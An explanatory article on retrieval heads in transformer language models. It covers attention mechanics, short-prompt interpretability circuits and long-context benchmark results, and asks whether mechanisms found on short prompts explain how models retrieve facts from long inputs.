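# Retrieval heads and whether short-prompt circuits explain long-context behaviour in language models

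## Attention heads, circuits and the question of long inputs

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, called a token, from the tokens before it. Nearly all current models use the transformer architecture, in which units called attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. A small share of those heads appears to be mainly responsible for finding a fact far back in a long input and bringing it to the answer. Researchers call them retrieval heads and first identified them by a retrieval score, which is the share of a planted sentence's tokens that a head copies while the model reproduces that sentence.

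Mechanistic interpretability attempts to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network. Its most detailed accounts of attention heads come from prompts of a sentence or two, but people now give models whole books and code repositories. Whether the mechanisms found on short prompts still describe the computation on long ones is an open question with several parts, which require some definitions to state.

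### What an attention head does

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common name is usually one token; a rarer one may split in two. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer of the model adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the running sum the residual stream and described it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, but every component takes its input from it and adds its output back. Writing $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$, and leaving out some normalisation steps,

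$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}.$$

The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, so a fact from an earlier passage must pass through at least one attention head to reach the answer. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model often studied in interpretability research, has 144 heads, with 12 in each of its 12 layers.

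A head consists of two halves that researchers can study apart. The query-key (QK) half decides where the head reads. It turns the vector at the current position $t$ into a query $q_t$ and the vector at each position $s$ up to and including $t$ into a key $k_s$, and compares them:

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query, and $A_{t,s}$ is the attention weight, the share of the head's attention at position $t$ that goes to position $s$. The output-value (OV) half multiplies each position's vector by a fixed matrix, and the head adds the average of the results, weighted by $A_{t,s}$, to the stream at $t$. Elhage and colleagues observed that the choice of source is completely separable from the content the head moves. In a one-layer model they studied, 10 of the 12 heads had an OV half that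 mostly copied, meaning that attending to a token raised the probability of that same token as the next output.

Suppose a head with $d = 4$ can read three tokens, "Rome", "is" and "in", whose keys have dot products of 6, 2 and 0 with the query. Dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 23.8, so the weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the OV half copies, the head strongly raises the score for "Rome" as the next token. If the input also contains 1,000 filler tokens whose dot products are 0, each adds 1 to the sum, which rises to about 1,024. The weight on "Rome" drops to 0.02, although its key and the query are unchanged.

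Trained models can reduce this dilution by widening the gap between scores. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, analysed a simplified model in which a factor multiplies all the scores, and found that the critical value of this factor grows as the logarithm of the input length. All tokens collapse towards a single direction when the factor is well below that value, and attention stops mixing tokens when it is well above. Some production models, including Qwen, already apply a logarithmic correction. Position also affects the QK half, because many models encode it by rotating queries and keys (rotary position embedding, or RoPE).

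### The cache, the sink and the induction head

Models write their output one token at a time. The keys and values of a past token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they never change, and the software stores them in the KV cache instead of computing them again. In GPT-2 small, the cache holds 18,432 numbers per token, a key and a value of 64 entries each for each of the 144 heads. The cache grows in proportion to the input, so long inputs need a lot of memory, which gives engineers a reason to discard parts of it. Once the software drops a token's entry for a given head, that head cannot read the token again.

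A head's attention weights must sum to 1, even when no earlier token is useful to it. The surplus attention goes mostly to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers through the Lens of Graph Neural Networks* (2025) gives a structural reason: the first token is a stable target because every later position can attend to it, while it can attend only to itself. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that the sink keeps a model from mixing its tokens too much. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports sink rates of 94 to 96 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, where the sink rate is the share of heads whose attention to the first token exceeds a set threshold.

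Many models begin every input with a special start token, and the evidence conflicts on whether the sink belongs to that token or to the first position. In the experiments of *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, models whose training inputs always included a start token lost the sink and much of their performance when the researchers removed that token. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) moved the start token of Llama-2-7B to the sixteenth position and found a sink there, but the sink at the first position barely weakened (from 0.93 to 0.92). Both the token and the position seem to contribute. A head that attends mainly to the first token may be idle only on that input, so a head that retrieves facts from long documents could look idle on every short prompt in a study.

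Of the mechanisms known from small models, induction heads are the closest to retrieval. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a text that contains the name Dursley, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and later breaks off after a second "Mr D". At the first "urs", a previous-token head in an early layer adds to the residual stream the information that the preceding token was "D". At the second "D", an induction head in a later layer forms a query that matches this information, attends to "urs" and copies it as the continuation. Because the induction head depends on the earlier head's output, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. The mechanism as described has no limit on the distance between the two occurrences, which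 is one reason to hope that a short-prompt mechanism might carry over to long inputs.

### Circuits and the evidence for them

The pair of heads in the Dursley example is a circuit, a small part of the model's computational graph that carries out one behaviour. The graph's nodes are the model's components, and its edges are the flow of information between them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), separates two ways of looking for circuits. One traces the computation behind a single input. The other defines a capability by a dataset of prompts and seeks the smallest set of components that reproduces the model's performance on that dataset. Strictly, the second method supports claims about the model only on that dataset, and so only at the prompt lengths it contains.

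Ablation, one of two kinds of experiment that support such claims, switches a component off and measures how performance changes. The crude form sets the component's output to zero, which can disrupt later layers that rely on its usual average level, so many researchers replace the output with its mean over a set of comparable prompts. If performance falls, the behaviour depended on the component in that run, but ablation does not show what the component contributed.

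An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, tests what information a head carries. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13", which a competent model continues with a number above 63. A second prompt replaces 1363 with 1301. The experimenter records a head's output on the second prompt and inserts it into a run on the first. If the model now gives more probability to endings such as 20, that head was carrying information about the starting year.

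*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard example of a short-prompt circuit, which performs indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small. The model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. Performance is usually measured by the logit difference, which is the right name's raw score (logit) minus the wrong name's. It averages 3.56 here, and a difference of 3.5 makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one.

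The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes and works in three main steps. Duplicate-token heads, active at the second "John", attend to the first "John" and detect the repetition. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) carry that signal to the final position and steer the next heads away from John. Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name, with an average weight of 0.59, and copy it to the output. Induction heads also contribute, but in an unfamiliar role, with their output serving as a pointer to the first "John". When Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, the circuit kept 87 percent of the logit difference.

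Their further tests showed that the account is incomplete even for the prompts it was meant to explain. Removing all three name-mover heads lowered the logit difference by only 5 percent, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over the copying. They also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the logit differences that remained. Random choices of heads gave similar results in both, but a deliberate search found sets for which the two differed by as much as 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference.

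Those prompts are very short. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the widely used interpretability library TransformerLens, prints a set of them token by token. "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" is 15 tokens long including a start marker, and a longer variant is 17. Wang and colleagues built theirs from 15 sentence templates, using names, places and objects that were each one token long, so that the same grammatical role fell at the same position and results could be averaged meaningfully across prompts. Long natural documents don't align this way. They are also unwieldy, because one head's attention pattern is a table with 225 cells for 15 tokens and ten billion for 100,000.

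Wang and colleagues did run one small test of length. They took the S-inhibition signal from prompts with a longer preamble and inserted it into ordinary prompts, and the logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. The signal evidently does not depend on absolute position. But they kept the distance between the two occurrences of "John" fixed, and a long input would increase that distance.

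### What counts as long

*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes context windows, the most a model can take in at once, growing from 4,000 tokens to 128,000, then to 1 million and even 10 million. Studies of model internals use much shorter inputs. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) calls 1,500 tokens a long context. Draye and colleagues trained their two main models on sequences of 64 and 512 tokens, which they consider in line with the field's practice. Their lengthened indirect-object prompts run to about 55 words.

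They also tested a model with a window of 8,192 tokens, which they had retrained to use only about 0.4 percent of its possible attention connections. It found a sentence planted in irrelevant text as often as its ordinary counterpart did (0.919 against 0.918). This hints that retrieval needs few connections, but they measured only accuracy and did not trace a circuit. They call interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens an open challenge. In studies of individual heads, "long" often means 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, while deployed models read hundreds of thousands, so a result at 4,000 tokens does not show how heads behave at those lengths.

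### Four versions of the question

The doubt about short-prompt circuits can mean any of four things:

- **(a)** On long inputs, different heads do the work.
- **(b)** The same heads do the work, but by a different mixture of mechanisms.
- **(c)** The same mechanism runs in the same heads and becomes unreliable.
- **(d)** Length is beside the point. The short prompts simply did not require retrieval, so studies of them could not have found the heads that perform it.

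The cleanest way to separate (a), (b) and (c) is to keep one retrieval task fixed, such as a stated fact and a question about it, and vary only the amount of filler between the two. Under (a), ablating the heads that mattered on the short version leaves the long-version answers largely intact, while ablating some other set of heads destroys them. Under both (b) and (c), the short-version heads remain necessary, so ablation can't distinguish these two cases and interchange interventions are needed.

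In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads send a mixture of two signals, one about the position where "John" first appeared and one about the name itself. Wang and colleagues patched the signals separately and found that the position signal contributes about 2.31 to the logit difference and the name signal about 0.99. If the ratio between two such signals shifted as the filler grew, while the heads stayed the same, that would be a case of (b). Under (c), the ratio should stay the same while the weight on the right passage falls, as it did for "Rome", and the errors should occur where that weight falls furthest. Artificially restoring the weight should then correct the answer.

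Testing version (d) requires comparing tasks at a single length. If a 50-token prompt with a fact and a question engages the same heads as a 50,000-token document, and a 50-token indirect-object prompt does not, the kind of task explains the difference. The indirect-object task is a borderline case because its name-mover heads do copy a word from earlier in the text, but they have only two names to choose between and nothing to search through. For (d) to be the full explanation, adding filler to the retrieval task must also leave the heads, the mixture and the reliability unchanged.

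More than one version can be true of the same model. A mechanism might degrade up to some length, as in (c), and be replaced by other heads beyond it. Backup heads make (a) especially hard to interpret. If an answer survives the removal of the short-prompt heads, other heads may already have been producing it, or they may have compensated only because of the removal. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter has to measure what the other heads contribute before removing any.

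## Behavioural tests of retrieval from long inputs

Researchers need to know how models fail on long inputs before asking which heads fail. In behavioural tests of these failures, experimenters control the input text and grade the model's answer without looking at its internal states. Different tests give quite different estimates of how serious the problem is, mostly because they require different kinds of retrieval.

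### Lost in the middle

The best-known result comes from *Lost in the Middle*, in which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The questions were 2,655 real Google queries. The other passages were those that a search system ranked as most relevant among the ones without the answer. Liu, Lin and colleagues varied the position of the passage containing the answer and counted an output as correct if it contained an accepted answer. Twenty passages came to about 3,000 tokens.

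Accuracy with 20 passages, in percent, varied with the place of the answer:

| Model | No passages | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Answering passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |

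GPT-3.5-Turbo shows the U-shaped curve the paper is known for. It did worse with the answer in the tenth passage than with no passages at all, when it had only its training to rely on. The curves for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct are much flatter, with less than 5 points between the best and worst positions. Position mattered less for those two models than the presence of 19 other passages, which lowered their scores by 16 and 26 points even when the answer was in the best position.

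A second task used no natural language. Models received 75, 140 or 300 key-value pairs of random identifiers and had to return the value for a given key. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every size, while the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6 percent at its worst position among 300 pairs (about 15,000 tokens). When Liu and colleagues stated the key before the list as well as after it, the same model scored 100 percent. It could therefore copy a value from the middle, and its failure depended on when it received the key. A key can influence how the model processes the matching pair only if it comes before that pair. Stating the question twice barely changed the results with Wikipedia passages, though, so models probably fail at the two tasks for partly different reasons.

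The U-shape has not held up as a general description. Even in 2023, the smallest Llama-2 model (7 billion parameters) favoured only the end of the input, while the 13- and 70-billion versions favoured both ends. *HELMET* (2024) extended the analysis to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with text near the end, and that on long inputs they often handled a fact in the middle better than one at the start. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models favoured the end on questions about computer code, particularly COBOL. Explanations of the U-shape, which mostly concern position encoding and attention to early tokens, have to account for this variation. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that even when models use the middle poorly, deleting it to save space removes any answer it contains.

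### The needle-in-a-haystack grid

*Needle In A Haystack* (Kamradt, 2023), a program released that November, became the standard test of long inputs. It inserts one statement (the needle) into a long text (the haystack), asks the model about it, and repeats this for a range of text lengths and insertion depths. The original needle was a sentence about San Francisco, and the haystack was a collection of essays by the investor Paul Graham. A second language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, graded each answer from 1 to 10. The result is a coloured grid of length against depth, in which green cells mean that the model found the needle.

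New models soon produced entirely green grids. Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues (2024), in *BABILong*, objected to using a language model as the grader and to using the same needle in every cell, which makes the whole grid depend on how easy that one sentence is to find. The bigger weakness is that the needle is conspicuous. The question repeats the needle's distinctive words, and nothing else in the essays resembles it, so a model can succeed by matching words and copying what follows.

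Developers still run the needle-in-a-haystack test. *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026) reports recall of 98.1 percent for its best model across lengths from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with 15 needle depths per length, and 94.0 percent at 256,000 tokens. According to the software vendor CodingFleet, GPT-5.5 reaches 96 percent and Gemini 3 reaches 99 percent with a single needle at 1 million tokens. A high score no longer separates good models from mediocre ones, though a low score would still reveal a serious fault.

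### Decoys, missing word overlap and scattered facts

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) kept the artificial format and varied the task. Some of its 13 tasks add decoys. For example, the text gives one "magic number" for "long-context" and another for "large-model", and the question asks for only one. Other tasks require the model to find every value attached to a key, or to follow a chain of assignments (X1 = 12345, X2 = X1, X3 = X2) placed far apart in the text. The rest involve finding the most frequent words in a list or answering questions from a document placed among irrelevant ones. Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models at six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 500 examples per task at each length.

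Most of the models were almost perfect on the plain needle test, but their averages over the 13 tasks fell steeply as inputs grew longer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B all scored between 96.5 and 96.9 percent at 4,000 tokens, but at 128,000 they scored 94.4, 81.2, 66.6 and 53.7 percent respectively. Hsieh and colleagues defined a model's "effective length" as the longest input on which it still beat 85.6 percent, the score of the older Llama-2-7B at 4,000 tokens. Only half of the models passed at 32,000 tokens, although their developers claimed at least that length for all of them. The cut-off is arbitrary, and small differences around it matter. Llama 3.1 8B has an effective length of 32,000 tokens because it scored 84.7 percent at 64,000.

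RULER's error analysis of one model, Yi-34B, gives more evidence about possible mechanisms. When the haystack consisted entirely of decoy needles, accuracy at 256,000 tokens dropped by about 40 points, and the model often returned a value from close to the correct one. It seems to have found the right region but failed to pick out the item. In a word-counting task at 128,000 tokens, it copied over 80 percent of its output from the worked example at the start of the prompt, which never happened on short inputs. On document questions, it drifted towards the answers it gave without any documents. These look like quite different faults, and an average over 13 tasks hides the difference. RULER also reports no results by depth, so its averages cannot show whether retrieval is worse from the middle of the input.

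*NoLiMa* (2025) removes the shared words that make an ordinary needle easy to find, so that only world knowledge or common sense connects the question to the needle. For example, if the needle places a character next door to the Semper Opera House, the question can be who has been to Dresden, and the model has to know that the opera house is in that city. *NoLiMa* tested twelve models with claimed context lengths of at least 128,000 tokens. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3 percent on short inputs to 69.7 percent at 32,000 tokens, where ordinary needle tests were already easy.

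Small models do far worse. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives unmodified baselines for two of them on NoLiMa and on a question-answering task called QA-1:

| Model and task | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QA-1 | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 |
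| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, QA-1 | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 |

Both models already get most NoLiMa questions wrong at 4,000 tokens, so length cannot be the only problem. But between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B loses nearly nine tenths of its accuracy on NoLiMa, compared with about a ninth on QA-1. Length appears to reduce accuracy more when the question and the relevant text lack shared words.

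A wrong answer on NoLiMa does not show whether the model missed the needle or found it but failed to make the connection. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts the benchmark to distinguish these failures by requiring the model to cite the supporting needle as well as answer the question. The inputs range from 10,000 to 1 million characters.

Kuratov and colleagues' benchmark, BABILong, scatters several facts through the text of books. The facts come from bAbI, an older set of 20 simple reasoning tasks. In the easiest task, a sentence states where Mary went and the question asks where she is. In a harder one, the model must work out where the milk is from two facts, that Mary got the milk and that Mary travelled to the hallway. The second fact doesn't mention milk, so a search for the question's words would miss it. The prepared inputs run up to 10 million tokens.

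Kuratov and colleagues considered accuracy above 85 percent satisfactory. On one-fact questions, most models met this threshold only up to 4,000 tokens, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B up to 16,000, and Gemini 1.5 Pro up to 64,000. On two-fact questions, no model met it with any filler. They concluded that popular models effectively use 10 to 20 percent of their context, a figure that people often quote without its conditions. Without filler, the median model scored 99 percent on one-fact questions, 64 percent on two-fact questions and 38 percent on three-fact questions. Much of the failure on the harder questions is therefore unrelated to length, so the one-fact results are better evidence about retrieval.

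### The same task in a longer input

A cleaner design uses questions that a model can answer and varies only the amount of surrounding text. In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) wrote true-or-false questions that depend on two facts, such as whether Samantha is younger than Julian, given that Samantha is younger than Julie and Julie is younger than Julian. They expanded each fact into a paragraph and padded the input to lengths between 250 and 3,000 tokens. Five models' average accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.68, even though these lengths were well within the models' stated input limits. Guessing would give 0.5 on this balanced set, so the advantage over guessing shrank from 0.42 to 0.18.

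In one version, the padding consisted only of further copies of the two key paragraphs, so the models had no irrelevant text to reject and almost nothing to search for. Accuracy still fell with length, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less than they did with irrelevant padding. Asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy at all lengths, but for most models it did not close the gap between short and long inputs. The exception was GPT-4, which benefited more from step-by-step reasoning as the input grew.

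Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested retrieval directly. They put the facts of a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end and filler between them. In separate runs, they asked the model to recite the facts and question word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice exam problems without error, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2 percent lower than on the short versions.

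Du and colleagues then made the filler less distracting, first by replacing the essays with whitespace and then by masking the filler so that no head could attend to it. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy at adding three variables from a list still fell from 97 to 47 percent, and its accuracy on school maths problems fell from 86.1 to 66.5 percent. Masking rules out the dilution described in the "Rome" example as the cause, but the masked tokens still increase the distance between the facts and the question. In another experiment, Du and colleagues kept that distance constant by putting the whitespace before both. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 percent for Llama and 17 percent for Mistral-7B, so distance cannot explain all of the losses either.

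The phrase "perfect retrieval" in the title of Du and colleagues' paper slightly overstates the result. Recitation and problem-solving were tested in separate runs, and a model that can recite a passage on request may still fail to retrieve it when asked to solve a problem. As a remedy, Du and colleagues had Mistral-7B recite the facts first and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. This raised its accuracy on the maths problems from 35.5 to 66.7 percent with 26,250 tokens of filler. The gain doesn't show whether retrieval had failed, because the procedure both forces the model to retrieve the facts and shortens the input, and either change could be responsible. Long inputs also harm larger models much less. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 added the variables perfectly with up to 30,000 whitespace tokens, and GPT-4o lost 7 points on the maths problems.

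Larger and newer models still become less reliable as inputs grow. Chroma, a company that makes retrieval software, found this even on simple tasks when it tested 18 models in 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) placed competition maths problems within longer inputs and measured accuracy losses of 12 percent for Qwen3.5-27B, 9 percent for gpt-oss-120b, 15 percent for Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 9 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking. The models also wrote much shorter reasoning, with up to 74 percent fewer tokens on average, so some of the lost accuracy may come from ending the reasoning too early rather than from failed retrieval.

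### Scores in 2026

Developers of frontier models now compete on a test called MRCR v2. The input is a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times and receives a different response each time. The model must reproduce one of these responses, for instance the third of eight. All eight requests match the question equally well, so matching words can narrow the choice to those eight but cannot identify the third.

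In March 2026 *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compared three models on the version with eight requests, and CodingFleet later added two more:

| Model | Score (percent) | Input length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76 | 1 million |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0 | 512,000 to 1 million |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6 | 512,000 to 1 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2 | 512,000 to 1 million |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.5 | 1 million |

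The score doubled from one OpenAI model to the next, but fell by more than half between Anthropic's models. A large context window evidently does not guarantee good retrieval of this kind, and retrieval does not always improve with general ability.

Scores for open-weight models, whose internals outsiders can study, are harder to compare. In January 2026 Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, listed MRCR scores of 55.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking, 45.7 for MiMo-V2-Flash and 44.2 for Kimi K2 Thinking, but did not give the input length or the number of repeated requests. It also listed Gemini 3 Pro at 89.7, so the setting must be much easier than the one in which that model scored 24.5. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) notes that developers use different versions of both the needle test and MRCR, and that Google reported Gemini 2.0 results on an internal version that outsiders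 could not run. The Stanford group therefore ran models on one common set of tasks.

Frontier models now rarely fail to find a single distinctive sentence, even in inputs of 1 million tokens, and they have largely lost the deep U-shaped accuracy curve that GPT-3.5-Turbo showed at 3,000 tokens. At the longest inputs, several 2026 models still confuse near-identical passages and are less accurate on problems that they solve in a short prompt. Small open models still have severe difficulty when the question and the relevant passage do not share words. Performance also depends on the material. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* found frontier models fairly stable on Java code from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens but fragile on COBOL. In agent use, *LOCA-bench* (2026) found errors that rarely occur in short contexts, including values that a model retrieved correctly and later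 distorted.

### What a score can locate

Behavioural tests can show that a model fails at a particular length, depth and type of question, which helps in deciding where to look inside it, but they cannot identify the components responsible. Suppose a model reproduces the fifth of eight responses when asked for the third. This error could arise in two ways that the test cannot distinguish. The heads that find the right response in a short conversation may be spreading their attention over all eight candidates, in which case the same mechanism has become unreliable, as in version (c) of the question. Or a long conversation may activate different heads that match the request but not its order, as in version (a).

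A score that stays constant as the input grows is just as ambiguous, since backup heads may have taken over along the way. Du and colleagues' result is ambiguous in the same way, because the heads a model uses to recite a passage may not be the ones it uses to supply that passage to a calculation.

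## The needle study that named retrieval heads

In a needle test, the experimenter knows exactly where in the input the answer is, so they can check which heads read that place while the model answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, an April 2024 preprint that gave retrieval heads their name. They published a revised version (2025) at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave an oral presentation there. Some numbers differ between the two versions.

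They examined open-weight models from four families: Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen 1.5. In each family they compared an original model with its derivatives, some trained further on long texts and some tuned for chat. One derivative was a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the model's MLPs.

### The retrieval score

The score measures how often a head reads the very token that the model is writing. The model answers a question about the needle, always choosing its most probable next token. For each token $w$ that it writes, the researchers take each head's attention weights and find the input position $j$ with the largest weight. The head has copied $w$ if position $j$ lies inside the needle and the token at $j$ is $w$ itself. If $k$ is the needle and $g_h$ is the set of needle tokens that head $h$ copied during the answer, then

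$$\text{retrieval score of } h = \frac{|g_h|}{|k|}$$

Suppose the needle is "eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park at noon", with one token per word, and the model recites it perfectly. While the model writes "sandwich", "Dolores" and "Park", one head gives its largest attention weight to the same word in the needle. When the model writes "sit", the head's largest weight goes to "sandwich", which is in the needle but the wrong word. For the other six words, its largest weight goes to the first token of the input. The head has copied three of the ten tokens, so its score is 0.3.

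The score depends on which token gets the most attention, not on how much it gets. A head that puts 0.4 of its attention on "noon" and 0.5 on the attention sink gets no credit for that word, although it may well have helped to produce it. A head that puts 0.06 on "noon" and spreads the rest over thousands of tokens gets full credit. The score also doesn't account for what the head writes, an omission that later detectors are meant to correct.

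An ordinary induction head can earn a high score. Once the model has written "Dolores", such a head attends to "Park" in the needle and copies it, which meets both conditions. Wu and colleagues argue that they did not just rediscover induction heads, because earlier work used models with under 1 billion parameters and studied learning from examples in the prompt. Those differences between the studies leave open whether the heads work differently. In this example, only the first word the model recites from the needle is clearly beyond an induction head, because the model has not yet written any needle word for the head to match.

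Wu and colleagues wrote three sets of tests to find a model's retrieval heads, each with a question, a needle and a haystack, and checked by hand that the model could not answer the questions from memory. They ran each set at 20 lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, with the needle at ten depths for each length, for 600 tests per model. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average score over all the tests exceeded 0.1. The ranking of the top heads settled after a modest number of tests, and using 100 needles instead of 10 gave the same result on Mistral-7B.

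The paper describes the 0.1 threshold as copying in at least 10 percent of cases, which is slightly misleading. A head can score 0.1 by copying one needle token in ten in every test, or by copying the whole needle in one test out of ten and nothing in the others.

### How many heads pass

Between 45 and 73 percent of the heads in each model scored zero, and another 25 to 52 percent scored above zero but below the threshold. Only 3 to 6 percent passed it. This share was similar in all the models, despite their different sizes and training.

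Very few heads copy most of the needle. The ICLR version gives the share with scores above 0.5 as 0.1 to 0.8 percent, while the preprint gave a true but much looser "less than 5%". A figure caption in the ICLR version still implies 3.2 percent for Llama-2-7B-80K, a version of Llama 2 with further training on long texts. However, the code repository, *Retrieval Head* (nightdessert, 2024), lists that model's ten strongest heads, and only six score above 0.5. The top two, head 19 in layer 16 and head 15 in layer 11, score 0.94 and 0.92. The sixth scores 0.56, the seventh 0.46 and the tenth 0.40. Six heads out of 1,024 is 0.6 percent, so the 3.2 percent in the caption is probably the share above 0.1, or about 33 heads.

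Wu and colleagues also measured how often a head copies at least one token of the needle, which they call its activation frequency. In every test, 12 heads in Llama-2-7B-80K did so (the preprint's introduction has 13, but its abstract has 12), as did 36 in Yi-6B-200K. The remaining retrieval heads were active only for certain content, some for "eating a sandwich" and others for "in Dolores park". The list of retrieval heads is therefore based on an average over needles, and later work found that the active heads also change from one token to the next.

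### What an average over lengths hides

Neither version of the paper breaks the scores down by length, so the published averages can't show whether long inputs use different heads. A head that copied the whole needle at the three longest lengths and nothing at the other 17 would average 0.15 and count as a retrieval head. A head that copied 15 percent of the needle at every length would get the same score. Some of the weaker heads on the list could therefore copy mainly on long inputs.

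The top two heads of Llama-2-7B-80K must work over nearly the whole range of lengths, because their averages of 0.94 and 0.92 over 600 tests leave room for complete failure at no more than one of the 20 lengths. According to the code's instructions, a quick run limited to 5,000 tokens is enough to find some of the strongest heads. nightdessert released a list of individual test scores for each head, which should make it possible to compare scores by length.

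Even the shortest of these tests has 1,000 tokens, far more than the prompts in short-prompt circuit studies. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Long Helps Short*, computed the same score with at most 512 tokens of filler, on two fine-tuned versions of a Llama-3-8B model. They compared 46 heads with scores above 0.1, and the heads active in retrieval were largely the same in both versions. So heads can pass the threshold on quite short inputs if the task requires copying from the text. This fits version (d) of the question, in which short-prompt studies missed these heads because their tasks did not require retrieval. But the underlying model had already been trained on long contexts, and Zheng and colleagues did not check whether the same heads score highly at 50,000 tokens.

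### Heads that exist before long-context training

Wu and colleagues call retrieval heads "intrinsic", meaning that a model acquires them in its original training on short texts and keeps them afterwards. Their main evidence is the correlation between the scores of matching heads in two models:

| Original model | Derivative | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-80K (further training on long texts) | 0.84 |
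| Qwen1.5-14B | Qwen1.5-14B-Chat (chat tuning) | 0.87 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Mixtral-8x7B (mixture of experts) | 0.91 |

Correlations between model families ranged from about −0.02 to 0.04. Wu and colleagues attribute this to differences in training, but the correlations would be near zero anyway because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Head 19 in layer 16 of Llama has no particular counterpart in Qwen, even if both models retrieve in exactly the same way. The near-zero values are more useful as a control, because they show that the high correlations within families do not arise merely from retrieval heads being in similar layers in all models.

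A correlation of 0.84 still allows heads' scores to differ between the original model and its derivative. If it is a Pearson correlation, as stated in the preprint, the original model's scores account for about 71 percent of the variation in the derivative's scores, and a few very strong heads can largely determine the correlation. The ICLR text uses both "Spearman" and "Pearson" for the same numbers. Wu and colleagues also do not explain how they tested the original Llama-2-7B, which has a context window of 4,000 tokens, on inputs of up to 50,000 tokens.

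Later studies tested the claim more directly. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, trained small models from scratch on sequences of 4,096 tokens and then continued at 262,144. They compared three designs with the same total attention capacity, divided into many narrow heads or a few wide ones. The counts of heads scoring at least 0.1 are averages over three training runs:

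| Entries per head | Before long training | After | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
| 256 | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.00 |
| 512 | 5.00 | 6.33 | 5.00 |

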